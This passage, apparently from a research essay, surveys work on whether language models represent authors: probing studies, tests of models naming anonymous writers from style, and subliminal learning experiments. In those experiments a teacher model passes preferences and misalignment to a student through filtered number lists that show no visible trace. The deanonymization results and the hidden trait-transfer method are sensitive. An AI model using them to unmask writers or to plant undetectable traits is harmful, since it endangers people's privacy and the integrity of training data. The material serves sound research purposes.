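Speakers from culturally conservative parties used simpler language in seven of the eight collections, after adjusting for economic ideology, the date and whether the party was in government. Among heads of government, speeches were about 0.2 standard deviations simpler for each standard deviation of cultural conservatism. In the parliaments, the effect ranged from 0.12 in Spain to 0.02 in Germany. If these numbers are treated as correlations, someone who always guessed that the simpler of two speeches came from the more conservative party would be right about 56% of the time for heads of government and 51% in Germany. The typical difference was far smaller than the one between two passages used as illustrations: one by the British Labour prime minister Gordon Brown scored 19.5 for complexity, and one by his Conservative successor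 David Cameron scored 7.0.

Economic ideology had no consistent relationship with complexity. Left-wing members of the British parliament spoke in more complex language than right-wing ones, but the reverse was true in Spain and Sweden. This fits the Polish and Lebanese results, where only social conservatism was linked to noun use.

Schoonvelde and colleagues didn't control for topic, and the formula is sensitive to it. Brown's passage ends with "environmental degradation", which has nine syllables. In a 100-word speech, replacing two one-syllable words with this phrase adds 0.8 of a grade. The environment is also one of the issues the researchers used to classify parties as culturally liberal, so a party that talks about it more could score as both more liberal and more complex.

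Sentence length has a different problem, because transcribers decide where many of the sentences in a speech end. The collection of speeches by heads of government, where the effect was largest, used English versions even for leaders of countries such as Poland and Greece, so translators may have affected sentence length too.

Politicians may also simplify their speech on purpose. Schoonvelde and colleagues cite research showing that politicians use simpler language when addressing less educated voters, and accept that their own results could reflect strategy rather than personality. Speeches at Dutch party congresses also became simpler, falling from about grade 16 to grade 7 between 1945 and 2015, a much larger change than any difference between parties. Findings about speeches may not hold for ordinary writers, since the title of a 2019 meta-analysis listed in Exaly's *Lucian Conway publications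 by year* refers to differences between politicians and private citizens in the use of simple rhetoric.

*Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons* (Tetlock, 1984) used confidential interviews, so the 89 members of parliament it studied weren't speaking to a public audience. It rated them on integrative complexity, the degree to which people see several sides of an issue and connect them. Moderate socialists scored highest, followed by moderate conservatives. Extreme socialists and extreme conservatives scored lowest, with no significant difference between them. Integrative complexity measures reasoning more than style, so low scores at both extremes don't necessarily mean short words and sentences.

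*Political Psycholinguistics*, a study of social media users, found effects of ideological extremity in 17 cases, most of them concerning content. Extremists used more words about anger, anxiety and death than moderates did, for example, and swore more. They also used more words expressing certainty and more expressing tentativeness, so their language was not simply more absolute. Comparing only left with right would miss this pattern, which resembles the similarity between left-wing and right-wing partisan news.

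## Checking whether a model represents the author of a text

Most links between style and traits are too weak to judge an individual by. A language model could still benefit from them, because it makes an enormous number of predictions in pretraining, and a weak clue about the writer can slightly improve many of them.

### Why prediction rewards guessing the author

Suppose a text could be by any of several authors. The probability of the next word is then

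P(next | text) = Σ P(a | text) · P(next | text, a),

where the sum runs over the possible authors a. The first factor is the probability that author a wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that a would continue it with that word. The formula works equally well if each a is a kind of author, such as anxious people.

For example, suppose half of all writers use a semicolon in 4% of their sentences and the other half in 1%. With no text to go on, the chance of a semicolon in the next sentence is 2.5%. Now suppose three of a text's first 50 sentences contain one. The odds in favor of the first group are

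(0.04 / 0.01)³ × (0.96 / 0.99)⁴⁷ ≈ 64 × 0.235 ≈ 15.

The three semicolons favor the first group by 64 to 1, and the 47 sentences without one reduce the odds to 15 to 1. The writer therefore has a 94% chance of belonging to the first group, and the chance of a semicolon in the next sentence rises to 3.8%. Mosteller and Wallace weighed "also" in the *Federalist* papers in essentially the same way.

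Researchers measure the quality of predictions in bits. A model saves one bit whenever it makes the actual text twice as probable. In this example, basing the prediction on the writer's group instead of always predicting 2.5% saves an average of 0.007 bits per sentence, or about one bit every 140 sentences. This saving is very small, but writers have many habits, and a training corpus contains billions of sentences.

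A model could improve its predictions this way without representing authors. It could just raise the probability of a semicolon each time one appears. Representing the author becomes more useful when habits go together. If people who use semicolons also tend to write "upon" and long sentences, a model could learn a separate link between each pair of habits, but a thousand habits form almost 500,000 pairs. The model would need far fewer links if it connected each habit to a single estimate of what kind of writer this is. That makes a representation of the author plausible, but a large network may have room for many separate links.

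### Do language models model people?

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that a language model, while predicting text, sometimes forms a partial and approximate representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, and that this representation then affects what the model writes.

Andreas illustrates both claims with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 such articles without author labels. A probe on the network's activations at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average for articles by the first type,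 89% of the text it generated was consistent with that type.

The probe may have reached 98% by finding a record of the statements so far rather than a model of a person with beliefs. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, noting which set each of the first five statements came from is enough to reach 98%. The remaining errors would come from authors who believe everything but happen to start with five statements from one set. Changing the starting state shows that the network uses what the probe found, but changing a simple record would have the same effect.

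Andreas also describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal values predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was high or low, and fixing that value at one extreme or the other made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews. A reviewer's opinion of a product is a property of the author, but words like "terrible" also reveal it.

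Andreas accepts that these experiments reveal only narrow parts of an author's mind, and that a purely syntactic model might still explain some of the results. The experiments also concern what authors assert or want rather than features of style such as punctuation, so a more specific test is needed to find out whether a model infers anything about an author from style.

### How to build a probe

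Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents a writer's anxiety. They recruit several hundred people, measure their anxiety with a questionnaire, and have each person write about both cooking and football.

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. The researchers run each text through the model and save the activations from one layer, often only those for the last token, since in most language models this is the only position that can draw on the whole text. This gives a list of perhaps two thousand numbers, h, for each text. The probe then estimates the probability that the writer is anxious as

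1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b. Researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose. A more powerful one might work out the answer itself from whatever the activations retain of the text.

To test whether a model represents an author's anxiety, researchers should train the probe on some people's texts about cooking and test it on other people's texts about football. Changing the topic guards against topic leakage, in which the probe predicts anxiety from the subject of the text. If the same people appeared in both sets, the probe could learn to identify each person and reproduce their anxiety label from training.

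A control with shuffled labels can catch this error. The researchers reassign the anxiety scores among the writers at random and train the probe again. Its accuracy on the test texts should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the probe is probably recognizing writers who appear in both the training and test sets.

Even a probe that passes these checks may have found only what is obvious from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees the words and letters of the text but not the model's activations. The share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves is

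(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best anyone could do with the full text, or 1 if nobody knows what that is.

A probe for whether statements are true provides an example of a convincing result. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, it recognized correct Spanish–English translations 97% of the time. A classifier based on wording, with the same training, scored 49%, no better than chance. By Garg's measure, the probe achieved 94% of the possible improvement over the wording classifier. No comparable result exists yet for probes of authors' traits.

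Finally, the researchers need to check whether the model uses what the probe found. They can add a multiple of w to the activations, which raises the probe's estimate of the writer's anxiety, and see whether the model's predictions change to match, for example by making "I" more likely. They should compare this with the effect of adding a random list of numbers of the same size, because any large disturbance can change a model's output.

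Asking the model about the author is easier, but its answers can be incomplete. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports that a network trained to answer questions about another model's activations accurately identified attributes of users and revealed information missing from the models' own answers.

### Excerpts from novels

In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations show which novel an excerpt comes from. They cut novels into excerpts of 10 to 100 tokens, ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and trained probes on the activations for each excerpt's last token. A simple probe could tell George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy, given long enough excerpts and activations from deep enough in the model. A more complex probe that had to choose among several novels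 was right 75% of the time. Three other small models gave similar results.

Sarfati and colleagues trained and tested the probes on different pieces of the same books, so subject matter could have helped the probes identify each book. Some pieces of *Silas Marner*, for example, contain the hero's name. Sarfati and colleagues point out that the probes confused books by the same author more often than books by different authors, which suggests that they picked up the author's style. But an author's books often share a setting too, and the three Jane Austen novels they used all depict much the same social world. Training on *Emma* and *Moby Dick* and testing on *Pride and Prejudice* and *Pierre* would have been a stricter test, though it still wouldn't have ruled out subject matter.

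Two further experiments suggest that much of the signal was content. When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the words of the excerpts, the probe still separated Eliot from Woolf at least 92% of the time. Shuffling destroys grammar and rhythm but keeps the vocabulary, including the rates of function words. They also trained probes to tell apart French novels by Flaubert, Hugo and Zola, and tested them on English translations:

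| Pair of authors | French originals | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| Flaubert and Hugo | 79% | 82% |
| Flaubert and Zola | 63% | 65% |
| Hugo and Zola | 65% | 63% |

The probes worked about as well in English, although translation replaces every function word. Translation preserves characters, places and events, and to some extent punctuation and sentence length. The experiment doesn't show which of these the probes relied on, but an author's habits with particular French words can't explain the result.

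### Information a model has but doesn't use

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, controlled for topic better. They studied encoders, which turn a passage into lists of numbers instead of continuing it. Three had learned to match academic passages by the same team of authors. The matching passages came from different papers, and the wrong answers came from the same field, so shared vocabulary helped little.

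The three encoders started from the same pretrained network and differed only in how they compared passages. One averaged the numbers for all the tokens in each passage and compared the averages. The second compared the passages token by token, and the third compared pairs of neighboring tokens. The averaging encoder found 12% of the matching passages in its top 20 results, while the other two found 49% and 50%.

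Probes recovered stylistic features almost equally well from the activations of all four encoders, including one that had not been trained to recognize authors. At the best layer, the probes explained about 58% of the variance in average word length and about 50% of the variance in the rates of "we" and "the". Yet some encoders used this stylistic information far better than others. A successful probe for function words therefore doesn't show that a model uses them to identify or describe the author.

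Kulumba and colleagues also tried to find the layer at which each encoder uses this information. They ran a passage by the wrong team through the encoder, replaced one layer's activations with those for a passage by the right team, and checked whether this restored the correct ranking. This worked reliably from layer 10 in the averaging encoder, and from layers 15 and 16 in the others. These layer numbers are hard to interpret. If the researchers replaced all of a layer's activations, as they describe, almost nothing of the wrong passage would have reached the later layers, and the ranking should have recovered whichever layer they chose. The finding about the probes doesn't depend on this experiment.

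### Age, gender and education

In 2024, Chen and colleagues published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an older chatbot model from Meta. Their accuracy was between 94% and 98%, which seems to show that the model keeps a detailed picture of the person it is talking to. Garg compared these probes with a classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations:

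| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Wording only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

The probes did not beat the floor by more than chance variation could explain. The "users" were language models playing people of a given age or gender, and their messages were meant to reveal the attribute. When Garg trained the wording classifier on conversations by one of these models and tested it on conversations by the other, accuracy for gender fell to 76%, so the classifier had partly learned how one model writes its characters. Garg concludes that the probe scores can't show whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users. Testing that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

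*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 user attributes, including gender, education and trust in AI, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. It used real conversations and a large set of adversarial prompts. The labels were each model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so the probes measure what the model would guess about them, which may be wrong.

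In one study, probes trained on artificial cues transferred badly to natural conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on messages in which users announce an attribute scored 0.99 on similar messages but 0.43 on natural conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70.

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether changing the representation changes the model's output. They trained a small add-on that compresses the activations for a conversation into 128 numbers and inserts these into a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. Training continued until the copy's answers about the user were similar to the original model's. They then shifted the 128 numbers by, for example, the average difference between male and female users to make the model treat a male user as female.

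In Llama 3.1 8B, such shifts changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for steering the activations directly and 13% for a random shift of the same size. The add-on had an advantage because it had trained on questions of this kind. The shifts were also imprecise, changing 37% of the answers about other attributes. But they also affected behavior that the add-on hadn't trained on. For example, changing the user's apparent intent altered whether the model refused the same harmful request.

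This is good evidence that models use guesses about their users, but not that the guesses come from style. To find out what style contributes, researchers could repeat the experiment with messages on the same topic that differ only in style.

Being able to read an attribute from a model doesn't guarantee being able to change it. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), researchers used probes to push models towards having no information about a user's demographic group, hoping to reduce stereotyping. On indirect questions, the models generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

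### Measuring the value of knowing the author

Each probe tests for an attribute researchers chose in advance. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern (2025) proposed a way to measure everything a model infers about an author without first listing the attributes. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Many of the nonzero entries correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a mention of San Francisco.

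The researchers would run many texts by one author, on different topics, through the model and keep the entries that are active in most of them. These entries are the author's persona. They would then force the model to keep one author's persona active while it predicts text by another, and measure how much worse its predictions become.

Gwern suggests, as an illustration, that knowing the author might improve prediction by 0.01 bits per character. On a 2,000-character post, that would be 20 bits, so a model forced to treat John as Jane would assign his words about a millionth of the probability. The researchers could give the model John's age, sex and location and see how much of the 20 bits this recovers. The rest would reflect subtler inferences.

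Assuming the wrong author probably hurts the model's predictions more than not knowing the author, so this measure could exaggerate how much the model gains from knowing the author. In the semicolon example, assuming the wrong group adds an average of 0.031 bits per sentence to the loss, compared with 0.007 for not knowing the group. Forcing entries to stay active may also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to authorship. To allow for this, researchers could force John's own persona, taken from his other texts, and subtract the resulting loss. If John writes about gardening in everything he publishes, gardening will also become part of his persona.

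In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment that also measures how much worse prediction gets with the wrong author, but uses a separate model for each author. They trained small networks from scratch on equal amounts of text by eight novelists, including Austen, Dickens and Twain, and tested them on held-out books. They repeated this ten times with different selections of text. For every held-out book, the network trained on that book's author predicted the text best.

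They then repeated the experiment with parts of the text masked:

| What remained of the text | Authors whose network reliably predicted their own books better |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8 of 8 |
| Content words | 6 of 8 |
| Function words | 5 of 8 |
| Parts of speech | 3 of 8 |

Function words alone therefore reflect enough of some authors' habits to improve prediction on a new book, and the difference between function words and content words was not statistically significant. This is evidence about the second factor in the sum over authors: different authors continue a text differently, even in their function words. It does not test the first factor, because each network was trained on only one author and did not need to infer the author.

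## Checking whether a model recognises a particular writer

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series and asked who had written them. It answered "Kelsey Piper". ChatGPT guessed the political writer Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper describes the test in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. Anyone can run this test because, unlike a probe, it doesn't require access to a model's activations.

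Opus 4.7 might have found Piper's name in her account details instead of recognizing her writing. To rule this out, she used a private mode, had a friend repeat the test on his own computer, and sent the text through the API, the interface for programmers. Opus 4.7 gave the same answer each time. It also named her from a pupil's progress report, a film review, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. With a fantasy novel, it needed about 500 words to name her.

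Subject matter may have helped with some of these. Piper points out that the first text was clearly the start of a political column, which leaves far fewer possible authors, and that the essay mentions her policy debating. Subject matter is a less likely explanation for the film review, because she had never published one.

### Attempts to repeat the test

Other people had mixed results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that Claude identified the columnist Megan McArdle from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, and from a shorter passage of a eulogy for her mother.

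The best informal evidence that a model can recognise a writer by style comes from a much less famous writer. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens describes giving Opus 4.7 two new paragraphs about a move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject that perhaps three throwaway comments in the model's training data connect with Stevens. Opus 4.7 reliably named Stevens. Stevens had also written the instructions around the paragraphs, but the instructions alone weren't enough for the model to identify the writer.

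The next day, the success rate fell from about 90% to about 15%, according to an update on the forum version of *Claude knows who you are*. Stevens couldn't explain the fall. Some commenters got the same result with their own writing, and others didn't. Commenters also found that a user's saved instructions carry over into private mode, and one found their approximate location in the text the chat app had sent to the model. Another pointed out that people who succeed are more likely to report it, and asked for a test on at least dozens of writers.

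Opus 4.7's wrong guesses were often close. One commenter asked for its top five guesses about several articles, and the wrong names all came from the same online community, though some of those people write very differently. When Piper tested it on the writing of a friend who had published little, Opus 4.7 named two of the friend's close friends. Piper thinks friends pick up each other's stylistic habits. But friends also share interests, so the model may have recognized the group from the topics they write about.

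### Remembering a text

A model can also name an author by remembering the text itself rather than recognizing the style. *Looking for the inner music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) tested Meta's Llama-3 8B on single sentences of 20 to 50 words from novels by 27 authors of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The model named the right author for 33% of the sentences, and for 88% of those by Dickens, without being given a list of candidates. It did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages (a correlation of .65). Hicke and Mimno conclude that the model had memorized many of the novels in pretraining.

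They then fine-tuned several models to choose between the 27 authors and tested them on a novel by each author that was not used in the fine-tuning. The two best models were right roughly 24% of the time, about 6.5 times as often as chance. One of them, Flan-T5 XL, had named the correct author for only one sentence before fine-tuning, so it was probably not relying on memorized texts. Even one sentence therefore contains some information about its author, although methods such as Burrows's Delta need thousands of words.

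That information isn't mainly in the function words. Masking them lowered accuracy considerably, but masking the same number of randomly chosen words lowered it by about 8 percentage points more for Llama-3 and half a point more for Flan-T5 XL. Removing punctuation and capital letters made only a small difference. Shuffling the words made Flan-T5 XL less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores word order.

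### Private reviews

To rule out memorized texts, researchers need writing that has never been public. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) uses 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship was ever public. Hal Daumé III, a researcher on the study who had been a program co-chair of the conference, ran this part alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

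Each model received one review and a prompt asking for the author's name, a list of evidence and a confidence level. The model had no candidates to choose from, no web access and no samples of anyone's writing.

| Model | Reviews with the right name |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

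A random guess among all 3,342 names would be right about 0.03% of the time. For 2,000 of the reviews, Desai and colleagues also gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, which raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

Machine learning researchers publish a lot, so they may be easier to identify than most people. Desai and colleagues also tested recent public writing, nearly all of it from after the models' training data ended. Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of new research papers, the author of 32% of new stories and novel excerpts, and the username behind 31% of Reddit comments of at least 200 words. In five runs on the Reddit comments, it was right every time for 25% and wrong every time for 63%, so these results are much more stable than Stevens's.

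### Which writers a model can name

Fable 5.2 recognised people far more often when they had written more online. It identified who wrote 2% of comments by Reddit users who had posted nothing in the same forum over an earlier 12-month period, 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts and comments there, and 69% for those with more than 500. It named every story author with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but identified the writer of only 4% of stories by people without a profile there.

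Fable 5.2 also did better on longer texts. It named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, but each group had only about 30 stories, and the longer ones may have been by better-known writers.

The best predictor of whether the model identified a writer was its own rating, from 0 to 3, of how familiar it was with them. Desai and colleagues asked for this rating separately, giving the model only the writer's name. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. The number of papers a reviewer had published was only weakly related to success (a correlation of .13).

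Letting a model reason for longer before it answers helps most with writers who are only slightly familiar to it. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, though there were only 19 such accounts. On accounts it rated very familiar, accuracy stayed at almost 90%.

All of this suggests the knowledge comes from pretraining. The blogger dynomight found some informal support by asking models who had written a new, unpublished post. Only two of ten chat models got it right, and five guessed Scott Alexander. But Llama 3.1 405B base, which was pretrained but never trained as a chatbot, answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", perhaps because a form on the blog once spelled the name that way.

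Later training can make a model more likely to refuse to use this knowledge. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Opus 4.8 refused much more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and never identified Stevens. Results also depend on how researchers ask. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments in several ways. It named the right user for 22 of them when asked a short question through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and for 181 when given the study's longer prompt through the API. Most of the difference came from refusals, so a model's failure to name someone is weak evidence that it doesn't recognise them.

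### How much of this is style?

Some reviewers practically identify themselves by citing their own papers. Among public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did so and 17% of the others. People who cite themselves may also have published more, which would make them easier to recognize even without the citations. Only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contained such citations, so they explain a small part of the model's success on these reviews.

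Knowing who works on a subject could explain more. To test this, Desai and colleagues used 34 new papers on language processing and gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each:

| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers for which it named an author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords about the topic | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full main text | 76% |

The increase from 53% to 76% doesn't measure style. The full text also contains methods, datasets and citations, which can suggest who the authors are. The questions also differed. With keywords or an abstract, the model had to name two researchers who work on the problem, and was explicitly told that the question was not who wrote the paper. With the full text, it had to name the authors. The 53% doesn't come purely from topic either, because the authors wrote the abstract in their own style. The difference is also only eight papers.

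Gloire and Mitra (2026) provide better evidence of how much topic matters in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*. They gave older models the titles and abstracts of papers along with five possible authors. When the other four candidates were also specialists, the best model picked the right author 42% of the time. Graduate researchers were right 11% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, so they are a poor baseline.

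Gloire and Mitra also counted how often the true author was on a model's shortlist, the smallest group of candidates to which it gave at least half of the total probability. This happened 84% of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields. When the other candidates worked on similar problems, it happened 62% or 52% of the time, depending on which database supplied them. The 52% result, from the most closely matched candidates, was no better than chance, because the average shortlist had 2.78 of the five names and a random shortlist of that size would include the author 56% of the time.

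Peer reviews make it easier to separate the author from the topic, because the subject of a review comes from someone else's paper. Opus 5.5 named 28% of the public reviewers when given the review, but only 2% when given just the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, so it wasn't just naming a leading expert on the paper's subject. But a review also reveals the reviewer's expertise and opinions. Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer partly from the words "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher" and partly from British spelling and slightly foreign syntax.

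The models' explanations also mention both content and style. Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned the review's technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less often when it mentioned the review's format. But explanations are weak evidence, because a model may make up reasons for an answer it reached another way. Piper found that the reasons were often "absolute nonsense" even when the name was right. Desai and colleagues checked thousands of factual claims in explanations from four other models and found 96% of them supported, though a claim can be true without being the reason for the answer.

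A stricter test would change style and content separately. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes shuffling a text's sentences, masking names and paraphrasing it to see which change stops a model from identifying the author. The ICML reviews would allow another test, because conferences usually ask several people to review each paper. Researchers could mask the content words in two reviews of one paper, give a model the two reviewers' names, and check whether it matches names to reviews more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

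### Paraphrasing as a test and a defense

Desai and colleagues did try paraphrasing. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to disguise the author's style and keep the meaning. This table shows how often Opus 5.5 then named the author.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 41% | 16% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Public reviews | 21% | 15% |
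| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% |

After the rewriting, the model kept about nine tenths of its accuracy on papers, so it must have relied mostly on content, or on features of style that the rewriting missed. On the private reviews, it lost more than half its accuracy. That drop is the study's best evidence that style matters, but it comes from only six reviewers, and the rewriting may also have removed details that helped identify them. Rewritten texts might also look machine-written, which could make a model less likely to name a person.

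Paraphrasing is therefore only a partial defense for people who want to stay anonymous. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what models have already learned from them. Someone trying to unmask a writer can also ignore the model's less confident guesses. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of the public texts, and it was right about 87% of those. The danger is greatest for people who have published a lot. People with little public writing are mostly safe from this method, but not from methods that match accounts mainly by what their owners reveal about themselves, such as the one in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

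### Imitating a writer from a username

A model might recognize a writer's text without being able to produce anything similar. To test this, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum for each of 565 Reddit accounts, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then gave each comment back to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it. This table shows how many accounts it named from at least one imitation.

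| | Identified from real comments | Not identified from real comments |
|---|---|---|
| Rated familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Not rated familiar | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 (0%) |

The imitations worked almost only for users whom the model could also recognise. This suggests that it has stored something like a profile of each of these users, which it can use both to identify and to imitate them. The profile may consist largely of the user's favourite subjects, since a comment on one of them could be enough to identify the user. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so it could have accepted caricatures that no human reader would.

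Other judges would make the test more convincing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) used separate programs for identifying authors and measuring style, and found that earlier models struggled to imitate ordinary people's writing even when given samples of it.

Naming who wrote private reviews proves that a model has kept knowledge about particular people from its training, but not that it has adopted their dispositions. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed about 8,400 ICML reviews, and the reviewers surely differ in temperament and politics, so it can't have adopted all of their dispositions. The Reddit imitations aren't evidence of adoption either, because Opus 5.5 wrote them on request.

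Recognising well-known writers also doesn't show that a model can infer a stranger's traits from style. Once a model has identified Piper, it can describe her politics from what it has read by and about her, even if nothing in her punctuation or function words reveals them. A fair test of this ability therefore needs writers the model doesn't recognise.

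## Checking whether traits pass through text that never mentions them

The hardest part of testing whether a model adopts an author's traits is keeping the author's opinions out of the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, avoided this problem by using lists of numbers, which contain no opinions. They made a language model prefer owls, had it write the lists, and trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too.

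### From owls to numbers

The experiment has four steps:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining answers. They then ask it many versions of the question "What's your favorite animal?"

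The students never saw the prompt about owls, but they chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Training on numbers alone doesn't explain this, because control students trained on lists from a model without the prompt didn't show the same increase. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment, here a broad tendency to give harmful answers, even after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They searched the data for signs of the traits, by hand and with language models, and couldn't reliably find any.

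van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with smaller public models and 10,000 lists per teacher. After training on lists from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 mentioned Trump in 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. (Naming a favorite politician is not the same as sharing that politician's views.) But the effect varied a lot. Qwen2.5 students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

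The new preference can also be too narrow to count as a disposition. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, always with the model's default instruction, which identifies it as Qwen. The best student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction, but in 13% without any instruction.

Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved set of weights. "Subliminal" is therefore a slightly misleading name, as Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025) points out. In psychology, a subliminal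 stimulus is something people could normally understand but don't consciously notice, whereas these lists of numbers contain no message that a reader could understand.

### Why shared weights matter

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why the base model matters. If the teacher and student start with the same weights (the adjustable values inside a model), one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever data the step uses.

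Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, express the core of the argument in symbols. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. Let J be a matrix that records how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

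δ = η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The dot product of this change with Δ shows whether it points towards the teacher:

Δ · δ = η · |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher unless the data show no difference between the two models. In that case, the student doesn't move at all.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for owls is a, and its output on number lists is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises its a to 1, which also raises its output on numbers to 1. A student that imitates those numbers will raise a and b equally, since both increase its output, and so will like owls more. If the student were a different model, whose output on numbers is b − a, it would imitate the same numbers by raising b and lowering a, and so would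 like owls less.

The theorem covers only a single training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on small networks. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student learned only to match three teacher outputs unrelated to digits, on images of random noise. It still recognized 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% by chance. On average, each training step pointed only very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When they removed that small part from every step, accuracy fell to 10%.

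Even when a teacher and student share weights, a trait passes between them only if it affects the outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then had students copy only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. Students with one simple type of network picked up about 41% of the confusion, while those with a type that keeps the two tasks more separate picked up almost none.

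The theorem doesn't apply to human writers. A person has no weights in common with a language model, so there is no shared starting point and no Δ. The theorem doesn't rule out a model absorbing a writer's disposition from style, but it gives no reason to expect this.

### A route that doesn't need shared weights

A model might still absorb a disposition through an association it learned in pretraining. If anxious people write "I" more, a model may have learned to connect frequent use of "I" with worry. Fine-tuning it on text full of "I" might then make it write more like an anxious person in general, including when it gives advice about a job offer. Any model trained on human writing could learn this association, whereas the shared-weights route relies on accidental links inside one model. Testing a student from a different model family is therefore a good way to tell the two routes apart.

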